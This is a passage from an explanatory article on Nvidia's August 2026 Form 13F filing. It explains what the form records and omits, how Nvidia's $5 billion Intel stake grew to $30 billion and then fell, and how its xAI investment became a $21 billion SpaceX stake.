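# Nvidia's August 2026 stock filing: its stakes in Intel and SpaceX and its exit from Arm

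## What did Nvidia's August 2026 filing show?

Nvidia is an American chip designer whose processors train and run most of the world's artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It also owns shares in other companies, several of which are its suppliers or customers. On 14 August 2026, it filed a Form 13F with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator. Large investors use this quarterly form to list the US-traded shares they held on the last day of the quarter, in this case 30 June. Nvidia listed shares in eight companies, worth a total of $63.44 billion. For comparison, its revenue was $96.2 billion in the quarter that ended on 26 July.

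Intel and SpaceX account for about 80% of the $63.44 billion. Intel, an old rival of Nvidia, makes the central processors in many of the world's personal computers and servers. It was struggling when Nvidia agreed in September 2025 to invest $5 billion in it. Elon Musk's SpaceX launches rockets and runs the Starlink satellite internet service. In February 2026 it took over xAI, Musk's AI company, which develops the Grok models. SpaceX now also rents out AI computing power, and revenue from that business grew sevenfold in a year, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX earnings*. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq in June 2026.

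Press reports also focused on Arm, which was not on the list. Arm is a British firm that designs processor architectures and licenses them to chipmakers, including Nvidia, which used to own a small stake in it. The full headline of Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia turns $5B Intel stock bet into $30B windfall* also mentioned a "new" $21 billion stake in SpaceX and a "complete exit" from Arm. The claims about Intel, SpaceX and Arm all have some basis, but they are misleading, mostly because of what a Form 13F leaves out.

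### What a Form 13F records

The form dates to 1975, when Congress added Section 13(f) to the Securities Exchange Act so that the public could see what institutional investors own. "Institutional investment managers" must file it. The SEC staff's *Frequently Asked Questions About Form 13F* (2026) applies that term to any entity that buys and sells securities for its own account, including corporations that manage their own portfolios. Only private individuals investing their own money are exempt.

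The rule applies to any manager that controls at least $100 million of the relevant securities on the last trading day of any month in a calendar year. The manager must then file four reports, for the December quarter of that year and the next three quarters, even if its portfolio falls below the threshold in the meantime. Nvidia has been filing since at least the end of 2023, when its listed holdings totaled $230 million, according to PortfolioSavvy's *13F Filings History of NVIDIA CORP*.

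Each form is due within 45 days of the end of the quarter. Nvidia filed its form for the June quarter of 2026 on the last permitted day, Friday 14 August, as it had for the previous two quarters. The values in the form were therefore more than six weeks old when the public first saw them. SpaceX's share price had fallen from $170.86 at the close on 30 June to $140 at the close on 14 August, which cut the value of Nvidia's stake from $21 billion to about $17.2 billion. Thairath Online's *Nvidias Portfolio* (2026) reports that Nvidia's Intel shares fell from $30 billion to about $22 billion over roughly the same weeks, after Intel announced on 12 August that it would issue $20 billion of new stock. On the day the form was published, the two holdings were together worth almost $12 billion less than it showed.

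The form also leaves out trades made after the quarter ended. If Nvidia had sold Intel shares in July, the August form would still have listed them. Nvidia's next Form 13F, for 30 September, listed 53.7 million fewer Intel shares, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia's Filing Shows 7.7 Million More SpaceX Shares* (2026). Readers could not have known from the August form whether that reduction had already begun.

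Filers should report only securities on the Official List, which the SEC publishes every quarter. The list is mainly shares that trade on US exchanges, plus exchange-traded funds and certain convertible bonds, options and warrants. (A warrant is a right to buy a company's shares at a set price until a set date.) Foreign companies qualify if their shares trade in the United States, which is why Nokia, of Finland, and Nebius, of the Netherlands, are among the eight companies in Nvidia's filing.

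The list excludes private companies, which have received much of Nvidia's investment. The technology site TechSpot noted that the list omits Nvidia's stake of about $30 billion in OpenAI and its investment in Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers. It also noted that Lumentum and Marvell were missing, although both are listed companies in which Nvidia had announced investments. That can happen when an investor holds a class of stock that isn't traded, such as convertible preferred shares. Investments made through a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company set up for one transaction, don't appear either. *Nvidia has $21 billion SpaceX stake, $30 billion in Intel shares* (Doan, 2026) reports that Nvidia used one in 2025, when it put as much as $2 billion into a financing for xAI that included a vehicle for buying Nvidia's own processors.

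The form can greatly understate Nvidia's interest in a company, as it did with Nebius. It listed 1,190,476 Nebius shares, worth $329 million, but left out a warrant that Nvidia held from a $2 billion investment and could not exercise before 11 September 2026. Counting the warrant, TechSpot put Nvidia's interest at 9.3% of Nebius and the investment at around $4.68 billion, of which the form showed less than a tenth.

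For each holding, the filer lists the company, the class of security, the number of shares and their fair value at the end of the quarter. For a listed share, fair value is the market price, so Nvidia's 122,764,805 SpaceX shares at $170.86 come to $20.98 billion. The value is not reduced for lock-ups, which are contractual bans on selling shares before a given date. Alphabet, Google's parent company, listed about 551 million SpaceX shares at roughly $94 billion in its own form that August, and practically all of them were under lock-ups, according to figures carried by Webull.

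Form 13F has no column for the price the filer paid, the date of purchase or the reason for it, so readers cannot work out a gain or loss from the form alone. It also does not show the filer's full exposure to a share price, because the SEC's staff tell filers to omit short positions, which are bets that a price will fall, and not to subtract them from the shares they own. An investor that had used a short position to protect itself against a fall in Intel would file the same form as one that had not.

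Nvidia reports the costs and gains of its investments in a different document, the Form 10-Q, a US company's quarterly report with its accounts and the notes to them. Nvidia's 10-Q separates "publicly-held equity securities", its investments in listed companies, including some warrants and convertible preferred stock, from "non-marketable equity securities", its stakes that are not publicly traded, mainly in private companies. The two forms also follow different calendars. Nvidia's fiscal year 2027 ends in January 2027, and its first three quarters ended on 26 April, 26 July and 25 October 2026, so none of its 10-Qs has a balance sheet for 30 June.

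### The eight holdings

The share counts below come from SentiSense's *Nvidia*, a page that republishes the filing. The weights are shares of the $63.44 billion total.

| Company | Business | Shares on 30 June 2026 | Value | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | Processors and chip manufacturing | 214,776,632 | $29.99 billion | 47.3% |
| SpaceX | Rockets, satellite internet, AI | 122,764,805 | $20.98 billion | 33.1% |
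| CoreWeave | AI cloud | 47,213,353 | $4.70 billion | 7.4% |
| Coherent | Lasers and optical parts | 7,788,161 | $3.07 billion | 4.8% |
| Nokia | Telecoms equipment | 166,389,351 | $2.21 billion | 3.5% |
| Synopsys | Chip-design software | 4,821,717 | $2.15 billion | 3.4% |
| Nebius | AI cloud | 1,190,476 | $0.33 billion | 0.5% |
| Generate Biomedicines | Drug design with AI | 833,325 | $0.01 billion | 0.02% |

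CoreWeave and Nebius are AI clouds, companies that rent out computing power for AI, mostly on Nvidia chips, so they are Nvidia's customers. SpaceX is also a customer, and Musk has committed it to building its AI data centers with only Nvidia hardware. Coherent makes lasers for the optical links in Nvidia's coming data-center systems, and Nvidia's engineers design chips with Synopsys software. TechSpot described every holding as either a supplier that Nvidia needs to move faster or a customer that it needs to keep buying. The portfolio therefore looks very little like that of an investor trying to spread risk. Critics call the investments in customers circular financing, in which a supplier funds customers who then buy its products.

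Nvidia bought its largest position, Intel, directly from the company at $23.28 a share in a private placement, a sale of new shares to a chosen buyer. Its investments in Coherent, Nokia and Synopsys were also part of announced partnerships, for fixed sums of $2 billion, $1 billion and $2 billion respectively. The press takes its figures for what Nvidia paid from these announcements.

### Why the total more than tripled in three months

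Nvidia's previous Form 13F, for 31 March 2026, listed seven holdings worth $18.37 billion, so the total rose by $45.07 billion in a quarter. The share counts rule out a buying spree as the cause. Insiderset's *Nvidia Corp Portfolio Stock Holdings* and Arkolith's *Nvidia Corp*, which preserve the March list, show the same number of shares in all seven companies as the June list does. Nvidia held 214,776,632 Intel shares on both dates, for example. It could have bought and resold shares within the quarter without either form showing it, but with all seven counts unchanged, there is no reason to think it did.

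| Company | Value on 31 March | Value on 30 June | Increase | Change in share price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | $9.48 billion | $29.99 billion | $20.51 billion | +216% |
| SpaceX | not reportable | $20.98 billion | $20.98 billion | – |
| CoreWeave | $3.66 billion | $4.70 billion | $1.04 billion | +28% |
| Coherent | $1.86 billion | $3.07 billion | $1.21 billion | +65% |
| Nokia | $1.34 billion | $2.21 billion | $0.87 billion | +65% |
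| Synopsys | $1.91 billion | $2.15 billion | $0.24 billion | +12% |
| Nebius | $0.12 billion | $0.33 billion | $0.21 billion | +166% |
| Generate Biomedicines | $0.01 billion | $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion | +35% |
| Total | $18.37 billion | $63.44 billion | $45.07 billion | |

The rise in Intel's share price accounts for 46% of the increase. Dividing the value of the Intel stake by the number of shares gives about $44 a share at the end of March and about $140 at the end of June. SpaceX accounts for another 47%, and the six smaller holdings, all of which rose in price, make up the rest.

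Nvidia's $20.98 billion SpaceX stake became reportable when SpaceX listed in June. Nvidia already held the stake in March, but as private stock, which the form does not cover. On a like-for-like basis, without SpaceX, the portfolio grew from $18.37 billion to $42.46 billion, or 2.3 times its earlier value, and all of that growth came from rising prices.

Other long-standing owners of SpaceX appeared in the same round of filings. Alphabet's stake dates from a $900 million investment in 2015. Harvard's endowment reported $2.2 billion of SpaceX stock, more than half of the $4.3 billion of US shares on its form. Fortune (2026) attributed Harvard's stake to an early bet on the company also.

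Sites that compare one form with the next tend to count any holding that wasn't on the previous form as a purchase. In an earlier case, when CoreWeave went public in March 2025, the total on Nvidia's form jumped from $305 million to $1.15 billion. PortfolioSavvy's history lists $897 million as "bought" that quarter, although Nvidia had already owned part of the CoreWeave stock as a private investor.

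Nvidia's share counts did not change in the June quarter, which drew by far the most attention, but purchases had driven the changes in the previous two quarters. In the last three months of 2025, the total rose from $3.84 billion to $13.10 billion, mostly because Nvidia acquired its stakes in Intel, Synopsys and Nokia. In the first three months of 2026, it added the Coherent shares and 22.9 million more CoreWeave shares, almost doubling its CoreWeave position.

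### The headline and the record

On 30 June 2026, Nvidia's Intel shares, which it had bought for $5 billion, were worth $30 billion. Nvidia still held all of them, so the "windfall" was an unrealized gain that had brought in no cash. The SpaceX stake was new to the form, but it came from Nvidia's earlier investment in xAI, which SpaceX later took over. Nvidia owned no Arm shares on 30 June, but it had sold them in the last quarter of 2025, and they were already absent from the form it filed on 17 February 2026.

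The Arm mistake seems to come from comparing lists a year apart. Tom's Hardware compared the August 2026 list with the one from August 2025, which included 1.1 million Arm shares worth $178.1 million. Arm does disappear over those twelve months, but the forms in between narrow the date. Arm was on the list for 30 September 2025, and Blarkad's *NVIDIA CORP*, which tracks changes between forms, marks the holding as down 100% on the list for 31 December. Filers may omit a position only if it is both below 10,000 shares and below $200,000, and the Arm stake was far above both limits.

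Nvidia added to its CoreWeave position between January and March 2026 and disclosed the addition in May. Tom's Hardware used the same baseline to report that the position had grown from 24.3 million shares to 47.2 million, which is correct for the year but misleading about when Nvidia added the shares.

Reports on the SpaceX stake were often only partly right. Barchart called it a "substantial new stake" but traced it to the earlier investment in xAI. Thairath Online called it an "increased stake" but explained that the shares had come from a previous deal. TechSpot's long article was the clearest, calling SpaceX a "newly visible" position.

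The Intel figures caused the most confusion in news coverage. Nvidia paid $5 billion for its Intel shares, which were worth $29.989 billion at the end of June, so its unrealized gain was $24.989 billion. Tom's Hardware described that gain as money the investment had generated for Nvidia, and its headline called the full $30 billion a "windfall", although that includes the $5 billion Nvidia paid. An earlier TechSpot article reported that the stake itself "was valued at $24.989 billion in the latest filing", which is $5 billion too low. That number cannot have come from the filing, because a Form 13F does not include the purchase costs needed to calculate a gain.

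The summary at the top of Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Discloses $21B Stake In SpaceX* also made an error, giving the Intel stake's mid-August value of about $22 billion as its value at the end of the quarter. Intel's price had fallen in between, and the body of the article dates the figure correctly. Across several reports, values of $22 billion, $25 billion and $30 billion for the Intel stake were thus attributed to the filing, though only the $30 billion figure appeared in it.

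## How did $5 billion of Intel stock come to be worth $30 billion?

In September 2025, while Intel was still in deep trouble, Nvidia agreed to buy $5 billion of its stock at a fixed price. When Nvidia received the shares three months later, they were worth almost $8 billion. Most of the remaining gain came between April and June 2026, when investors began to expect that AI would greatly increase sales of Intel's processors and might also bring its factories to full capacity. The Form 13F valued the stake as of 30 June, when it happened to be within 1% of its highest closing value. By early December the share price had fallen 58% from that level.

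### Intel's position in 2025

Intel grew with the personal computer industry but missed the move to smartphones after 2007. It fell further behind when the AI boom made Nvidia the world's most valuable company. Intel lost nearly $19 billion in 2024 and another $3.7 billion in the first half of 2025, according to Value The Markets' *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in struggling rival Intel*, and it planned to cut a quarter of its workforce by the end of 2025. Its 2025 revenue was $52.9 billion, the same as in 2024.

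Intel was also spending heavily on factories. Many chip designers, including Nvidia, pay a foundry to make their chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC leads that business. Intel has always made chips of its own design. It wanted to become a foundry for other companies too, but it had few outside customers to share the cost of its plants. Reuters' *Nvidia takes $5 billion stake in Intel under September agreement* (2025) said years of missteps and expensive expansion had drained the company's finances. Lip-Bu Tan, who became chief executive in 2025, said in Intel's *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026) that a year earlier people had been asking whether Intel could survive.

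The US government invested first. On 22 August 2025 President Trump announced that it would take about a tenth of Intel, a couple of weeks after he had called Tan conflicted and unfit for the job (Price and Liedtke, 2025). The government agreed to buy 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, which was below the market price, using $8.9 billion that it already owed or had promised Intel. According to Evertiq's *US government takes 9.9% stake in Intel* (2025), $5.7 billion came from unpaid grants under the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes American chip-making, and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a program to secure a domestic supply of chips for the Defense Department. In effect, Intel had to give up shares for grants that it had expected to get without doing so. The stake is passive, meaning that the government has no board seat and generally votes with the board.

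SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, also put money into Intel in the same quarter. Nvidia was therefore joining a rescue that had already begun.

### The purchase agreement and the joint processors

Nvidia and Intel signed the purchase agreement on 15 September 2025 and announced it three days later. Nvidia agreed to buy 214,776,632 shares at $23.28 each, a little less than Intel's last closing price before the announcement. The total cost was $4,999,999,993, as close to $5 billion as whole shares allow. Because this was a private placement, Intel issued new shares and received the money itself.

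Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice that US companies file about important events, states that the agreement gave Nvidia no governance or information rights beyond those of other shareholders. Nvidia can vote its shares, but they don't entitle it to a board seat or to private information about Intel's plans.

The purchase needed antitrust clearance because the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to notify the US authorities of large acquisitions and wait a set period before completing them. The Federal Trade Commission cleared the deal in early December, according to Williams in *Nvidia Intel Stake Finalised With $5 Billion Share Purchase*. Nvidia paid in cash and received the shares on 26 December. Intel had 4,994 million shares outstanding the next day, which puts Nvidia's stake at 4.3%. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia finalizes $5B purchase of Intel shares* (2025) gives 4.4%.

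Alongside the investment, Nvidia and Intel (2025) announced that they would develop several generations of processors together. For data centers, Intel plans to build custom central processing units (CPUs), which Nvidia will use in its own AI systems and also sell. For PCs, Intel plans to build a chip that combines its processor with Nvidia's RTX graphics. The companies plan to connect their designs with NVLink, Nvidia's high-speed link between chips. Intel's processors use x86, the instruction set that most PC and server software is written for, so Nvidia gains a way to sell complete systems to customers who depend on that software.

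Nvidia's purchase price stayed at $23.28 a share while Intel's stock rose between the agreement and the closing. The stock gained nearly 23% on the day of the announcement, its biggest one-day rise since 1987, and kept climbing through the autumn. On 29 December, when Intel disclosed the closing, the price was $36.85 (TradingPedia, 2025), which gave Nvidia a paper gain of $2.9 billion on shares it had owned for three days.

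### What the shares were worth on each date

At the end of June, Intel's share price was $139.63, so the same 214,776,632 shares were worth $29.99 billion. The price was $116.35 higher than what Nvidia had paid per share, or about six times as much.

The table uses 214.78 million shares throughout, so only the price changes. Nvidia's actual holding was a quarter smaller by 30 September, so the last three values overstate what its stake was worth.

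| Date | Intel share price | Value of 214.78 million shares | Multiple of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | $23.28 | $5.0 billion | 1.0 |
| 31 December 2025 | about $37 | $7.9 billion | 1.6 |
| 31 March 2026 | about $44 | $9.5 billion | 1.9 |
| 30 June 2026 | $139.63 | $30.0 billion | 6.0 |
| 14 August 2026 | about $102 | about $22 billion | 4.4 |
| 30 September 2026 | $120.23 | $25.8 billion | 5.2 |
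| 30 October 2026 | $65.76 | $14.1 billion | 2.8 |
| 4 December 2026 | $58.21 | $12.5 billion | 2.5 |

The September and October prices are closing prices from finanzen.at's *Intel Stock's October Was Its Worst Month Since at Least 1980* (2026). The last price, from finanzen.ch's *Intel Aktie News* (2026), is from about an hour after trading opened in New York that day.

Nvidia had a gain of $25 billion on its Intel stock on 30 June. Of that, $2.9 billion had built up by the end of 2025, $1.6 billion came in the first three months of 2026, and $20.5 billion, or 82%, came between April and June. Intel's share price peaked at a record close of $140.94 on 22 June. A form dated three months earlier or four months later would have shown a more ordinary gain, with the stock worth two or three times its cost.

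The US government did slightly better than Nvidia because it had paid less per share. Its 433.3 million shares were worth $60.5 billion at the June price, almost seven times the $8.9 billion it had paid.

### Why the price tripled between April and June

Intel had long treated AI as a market where it was losing, because AI models are trained mainly on graphics processors (GPUs) and similar accelerators. But every AI server also needs CPUs, which prepare data, run ordinary software and coordinate the accelerators. CPUs matter more when AI systems work as agents, because an agent repeatedly uses other programs during a task. Tan told investors in April that customers were installing more CPUs for each accelerator than before. He said that training usually uses eight GPUs for each CPU and thought that agents could bring the ratio close to one to one, according to Barchart's *Intel Stock Proves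 That AI Is Bigger Than the Internet* (2026).

Intel's sales support that forecast so far, though Tan has an obvious interest in making it. Revenue in Intel's data-center and AI unit, which sells Xeon server processors, grew 9% year on year in the last quarter of 2025. Intel (2026) reported that the unit's revenue grew 22% in the first quarter of 2026, when total revenue rose 7% to $13.6 billion. Excluding one-off and other items, Intel earned 29 cents a share that quarter. The company had forecast zero, and analysts had forecast one cent. On 24 April, the day after those results, the shares rose by as much as 25% and passed their previous record, set during the dot-com boom in 2000.

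Growth then sped up further. In the second quarter, data-center revenue rose 59% and total revenue rose 25% to $16.1 billion, well above Intel's forecast of $13.8 billion to $14.8 billion. Intel (2026) published those figures after the quarter had ended, so they can't have moved the price before 30 June. But they show that investors who bought in May and June were right about demand for server processors.

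Intel also reported a net loss of $11.0 billion for the second quarter, largely because its share price rose. Some of the government's shares are held in escrow until Intel does the work for Secure Enclave and is paid for it. Intel has to record any rise in the value of those shares as a loss, which came to about $12.5 billion between April and June. That loss involved no cash, and Intel's operations made a profit of $1.8 billion.

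Shortages helped Intel turn demand into profit. The company could not make enough processors for any of its main businesses, and its chief financial officer, David Zinsner, said that first-quarter revenue would have been meaningfully higher with more supply. Intel raised prices and sold inventory that it had previously set aside, which helped lift its gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) 6.5 percentage points above its forecast. Investors had reacted differently in January, when Intel blamed supply constraints for a weak forecast and the shares fell 17% in a day, as Barchart's *As Intel Releases Its Core Series 3 Processors* (2026) recounts. By April Intel's factories were producing more, so investors saw the shortage as a sign that the company could charge higher prices.

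Hopes for the foundry business also lifted the shares, although there was much less evidence to support them. On 8 May, the Wall Street Journal reported that Apple had signed a preliminary deal, after more than a year of talks, for Intel to make some of its chips. Intel's shares closed 13.9% higher, according to SiliconANGLE's *Intel shares jump on reported chip production deal with Apple* (2026). They rose another 11% on 18 June, when Trump announced that Apple had agreed to work with Intel. Neither company confirmed the agreement that day. The Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon, quoted in Axios' *Intel shares surge 11% after Trump touts deal with Apple* (2026), expected small runs of less important chips at first. Rasgon also thought the shortage of advanced manufacturing capacity was making customers consider Intel more seriously than they otherwise would.

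In April, Intel also joined Terafab, a chip-manufacturing project of Musk's companies SpaceX, xAI and Tesla, and Tesla planned to use Intel's next manufacturing process. But in the first quarter, Intel's foundry took in only $174 million from outside customers, about 1.3% of Intel's total revenue. Nearly all of the foundry's $5.4 billion in sales came from Intel's own product divisions, and it made an operating loss of $2.4 billion. Tan did not expect customers' first design commitments for the next process until the second half of 2026, with factory revenue to follow.

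Finally, AI enthusiasm lifted almost every chip stock. By 24 April the PHLX Semiconductor Index, which tracks the main US-listed chip companies, had risen for 17 trading days in a row and gained 41%. Intel gained more than 80% over about the same period. Much of that came before the company published any results, as the shares touched $70.32 on 17 April, almost 60% above their price at the end of March. By 10 August the index was up nearly 75% for the year, according to Euronext, while Intel had nearly tripled. The sector's rise therefore explains a large part of the increase, perhaps close to half by that date, but Intel did far better than its peers.

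Most of the $20.5 billion that Nvidia gained on its Intel shares between the end of March and the end of June came from investors paying more for each dollar of Intel's sales, in the belief that much greater sales and profits would follow. Demand for server processors was real, and Intel's revenue grew 19% from the first quarter to the second, but the company's value more than tripled, from about $222 billion to about $704 billion. It rose from roughly 4 times annual revenue to 11 times, taking annual revenue as each quarter's revenue multiplied by four. A gain that depends on expectations can disappear quickly if the outlook changes.

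### The summer fall and the stock offering

Nvidia's Intel stake lost about $8 billion in value between 30 June and 14 August. Thairath Online linked the loss to Intel's issue of new stock, but misdated the announcement to 12 August, the day the sale was due to close. Intel had announced the sale on Monday 10 August as a plan to raise $15 billion, and enlarged it to $20 billion within hours.

Intel priced the new shares at $95 each (Intel, 2026), 2.6% below Monday's close, which was therefore about $97.50. The shares had fallen more than 4% that day, so they had closed at about $102 the previous Friday. They were back at about $102 by 14 August. On these rounded figures, the whole fall from $139.63 came before Intel announced the offering. Some shareholders may have sold in anticipation, since several analysts had said the high share price made a stock sale more likely. But no single piece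 of bad news explains the drop. Second-quarter results beat Intel's forecast, although the company expected third-quarter revenue to be almost flat, at $15.8 billion to $16.8 billion.

The offering was Intel's first public sale of stock since it listed in 1971, according to Bloomberg figures in Channel Insider's *Intel Prices $20 Billion Stock Offering as AI, Foundry Spending Accelerates* (2026). Intel sold 210.5 million shares and gave the banks an option to buy another 31.6 million. It eventually raised $23 billion, which matches the sale of all those shares at $95 each. It planned to use the money for general purposes such as new equipment and factories.

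Such a sale dilutes existing shareholders, so each owns a smaller part of the company. Intel had 5,043 million shares before the offering and about 5,285 million after, so a holder of 214.78 million shares went from owning 4.3% of Intel to 4.1%. But dilution is different from a fall in price. Nvidia still had the same number of shares after the offering, and Intel had $23 billion more in cash.

Dilution alone caused only a tiny loss in value, because Intel sold the new shares for nearly the market price. At Monday's close, Intel's 5,043 million shares were worth about $492 billion. Adding the $23 billion from the sale and dividing by 5,285 million shares gives $97.42 a share, 12 cents less than before. That is a loss of about $25 million on Nvidia's original holding. Bank fees reduced the value by a few more cents a share. Nvidia would have lost much more if Intel had sold the stock at half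 the market price.

Dilution reduces earnings per share until Intel earns a return on the new money, because profits are now spread over almost 5% more shares. Investors can also take a stock sale as a sign that managers think the price is high. That may explain Monday's fall of more than 4%, which cut the value of Nvidia's stake by roughly $900 million. This loss was many times the cost of dilution, but the shares regained it within the week.

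### The October crash

Intel's shares recovered to $120.23 by the end of September. They then fell 45% in October, their worst month since at least 1980. About half of that loss came on 30 October, when they dropped from $92.07 to $65.76 after the company reported third-quarter results.

Intel (2026) reported that total revenue had risen 21% in the quarter and data-center revenue 78%. But the company forecast fourth-quarter revenue of $15 billion to $16 billion and adjusted earnings of 25 cents per share, when analysts expected about $17 billion and 43 cents. It also expected its gross margin to drop from 43% to 38%. An accident at its factory in Israel accounted for about $300 million of the revenue shortfall (IBTimes Australia, *Intel Stock Crashes 27% in Worst Day in Decades*, 2026).

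The main problem was PCs. Memory chips had become scarce and expensive, which raised PC prices, so customers bought fewer machines. Intel's PC unit was still its largest, with quarterly revenue of $8.1 billion, down 5%. In April, Intel had predicted that the number of PCs sold would fall by more than a tenth in 2026. In October, it predicted a further 10% fall in 2027 and said it did not expect its operations to bring in more cash that year than it would spend on factories and equipment. These were serious changes for a company whose share price depended on growth several years away.

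Other chip stocks also fell on 30 October. AMD, Intel's main rival in PC and server processors, lost 10.9% and Nvidia lost 4.2%, according to The Vanguard USA's *Intel stock falls nearly 29%, US stake loses $12 billion* (2026). Intel's 28.6% drop was far larger, so most of it reflected the company's own forecast.

The demand for server processors that drove the spring rally has continued. On 1 December, Zinsner said that Intel could not meet all of it in 2027 either, according to finanzen.at's *Is Intel Stock a Buy* (2026). But investors now pay much less for the same growth. At $58.21 a share, Intel is worth about $308 billion, or 4.7 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, close to the multiple at the end of March.

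### Did Nvidia's backing cause the recovery?

Nvidia's announcement raised Intel's share price by a little under $6 on 18 September 2025, adding about $1.2 billion to the value of the shares that Nvidia had agreed to buy. Investors' confidence also seems to have lasted beyond that day. By 10 December, Intel's shares had risen 106% in six months although its results had yet to improve, and The Motley Fool's *Prediction* (2025) attributed the buying to hopes for the Nvidia partnership. But those six months began in June, so they also include the investments by the government and SoftBank.

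The money helped Intel too. In October 2025, Zinsner named Nvidia alongside the government and SoftBank when he described how Intel had strengthened its balance sheet. But Nvidia's $5 billion was only about 13% of the $37.4 billion in cash and short-term investments Intel held at the end of the year. It arrived on 26 December, too late to have paid for much of the extra output in early 2026.

The timing is the strongest evidence against Nvidia as the main cause. Even if Nvidia gets credit for the entire rise from the announcement to the end of March 2026, including whatever the government, SoftBank and the rest of the chip industry contributed, that is only about $4 billion of the $25 billion gain. The shares' 17% fall in January also came less than a month after Nvidia completed its purchase. The rally that produced the other $20.5 billion started more than six months after the announcement,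 during a general surge in chip stocks, and accelerated when Intel reported strong sales of its existing server processors.

The joint processors had little to do with those sales. Intel did not list any of them in its business highlights for the first two quarters of 2026. It did list Nvidia's choice of the standard Xeon 6 as the CPU for one of Nvidia's new AI systems, but Xeon was already the most widely used processor for that role. Intel had also said in October 2025, two months before it received Nvidia's money, that demand exceeded supply and would probably continue to do so into 2026.

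Nvidia's backing could plausibly have had an indirect effect, by persuading customers such as Apple that Intel would survive long enough to make their chips, since a chip designer commits to a manufacturer for years. But the Journal reported that Apple and Intel had been in talks for more than a year, so they were negotiating by May 2025 at the latest, at least four months before Nvidia's announcement. Rasgon attributed customers' new interest to the shortage of capacity.

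## How did Nvidia come to own $21 billion of SpaceX stock?

Nvidia bought preferred stock in xAI while xAI was still independent, and SpaceX exchanged that stock for its own when it took over xAI in February 2026. Nvidia probably paid between $10 billion and $11.4 billion in total. Most press reports put the cost at $10 billion, but that much spent in xAI's last funding round would have yielded only about 95 million of Nvidia's 122.8 million SpaceX shares. Nvidia probably got the rest from xAI stock it bought in earlier rounds at lower prices.

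### The fund that buys chips for xAI

The Business Times' *Nvidia has US$21 billion SpaceX stake, US$30 billion in Intel shares* mentions only one investment by Nvidia in xAI, the 2025 financing of up to $2 billion that included a special-purpose vehicle for buying Nvidia processors. The vehicle seems to have given Nvidia part of a leasing business and no xAI stock, so that investment almost certainly did not grow into the $21 billion stake, though a reader of the article could easily conclude that it did.

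In January 2026, Apollo, an American investment firm that arranged much of the borrowing, described what appears to be the same financing. *GPU Lease Financing to Support xAI’s Second Data Center* (2026) identifies the buyer as Valor Compute Infrastructure, a fund managed by the investment firm Valor Equity Partners. It was spending $5.4 billion on data-center equipment, including Nvidia's GB200 processors, to lease to a subsidiary of xAI. Funds managed by Apollo led $3.5 billion of the financing. Nvidia joined the Valor fund as an "anchor" limited partner, meaning a major early investor with no part in running the fund.

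According to Apollo's *VCI Asset Holdings 2*, a summary of a February 2026 deal, Valor and Apollo set up a new company with $3.5 billion of debt, at 7.375% interest, and $1.9 billion of equity. The company buys processors directly from the manufacturer and leases them to SpaceX for five years. SpaceX also pays running costs, such as insurance and maintenance. The lenders have first claim on the company's assets. The fund's investors receive quarterly payments and keep whatever the processors are worth when the lease ends. xAI spreads the cost of the hardware over several years, while the chip supplier makes its sale at the start.

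SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed shortly before its listing, describes three equipment leases with Valor that will cost $20.2 billion over their terms. SpaceX's subsidiaries paid $885 million of that in 2025 and $1.9 billion in the first four months of 2026. SpaceX had to disclose the leases because Valor's founder, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board. In November 2025, an xAI subsidiary also sold some of its AI hardware and leased it back, and SpaceX records that deal as $4.5 billion of debt.

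Nvidia's share of the fund probably did not turn into SpaceX stock. The takeover terms cover xAI's stock and rights to that stock, such as employees' options, and an interest in a leasing fund is neither. SpaceX also names 30 Valor entities that own its shares, and Valor Compute Infrastructure is not among them.

Nvidia's own accounts fit this reading. In its 10-Q for the July quarter, Nvidia (2026) reported $3.3 billion of investments in "infrastructure financiers", separately from its other private stakes. It used the equity method for them, recording its share of each company's profit or loss. Nvidia did not name the financiers, but a fund that buys chips and leases them out matches the description.

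### The last funding round before the takeover

xAI closed a $20 billion funding round in January 2026, and NDTV Profit reports that Nvidia supplied half of it. Asianet Newsable traces the $10 billion figure to CNBC, which cited one person familiar with the matter. TechSpot and IBTimes UK's *Nvidia Joins SpaceX Mega Investor Club* give the same amount, but neither adds independent evidence for it, so the whole press consensus may rest on a single anonymous source.

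SpaceX's registration statement includes xAI's accounts, which help to check that figure. Investors in the round bought Series E preferred stock at $75.46 a share. At that price, the 265 million Series E shares xAI had authorized come to $20 billion, the reported size of the round. If xAI had been sold or wound up, these investors would have been entitled to at least their money back before common shareholders received anything.

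By 31 December 2025, xAI had already issued 179.2 million of those shares for $13.5 billion, leaving about $6.5 billion to raise in January. Unless xAI raised the limit, Nvidia must have paid at least $3.5 billion of a $10 billion investment in 2025. January, the date the press gives for the whole investment, was probably just when the round closed.

Nvidia had put some money behind xAI before then. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told CNBC in the autumn of 2025 that his only regret was not giving xAI more, according to AktienCheck's *Nvidias geheimes Aktiendepot*. He may have meant the chip-leasing fund, xAI's stock or both.

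### How xAI stock became SpaceX stock

SpaceX took over xAI on 2 February 2026, in a deal that valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, up from previous valuations of $800 billion and $230 billion. KSL's *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* describes it as the largest takeover on record, ahead of Vodafone's $203 billion purchase of Mannesmann in 2000. Musk controlled both companies, so the price was not negotiated between independent parties.

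SpaceX paid for xAI in its own stock, giving 0.1433 of a share for each xAI share, although some xAI staff could take cash instead. SpaceX split each of its shares into five in May 2026, so one xAI share became 0.7165 of a current SpaceX share. Nvidia's preferred stock in xAI became SpaceX Class A common stock, the class that SpaceX later listed, and Nvidia lost its right to be repaid first.

The exchange ratio gave Series E investors no immediate profit. Dividing $75.46 by 0.1433 gives $526.59 for each SpaceX share, which was SpaceX's official estimate of its share value at the time of its 5-for-1 stock split. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Holders Sign Off on 5-for-1 Stock Split Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that the split reduced this estimate to about $105.32. Investors who had bought xAI stock in the Series C round, at $21.65, already held shares worth about three and a half times what they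 had paid.

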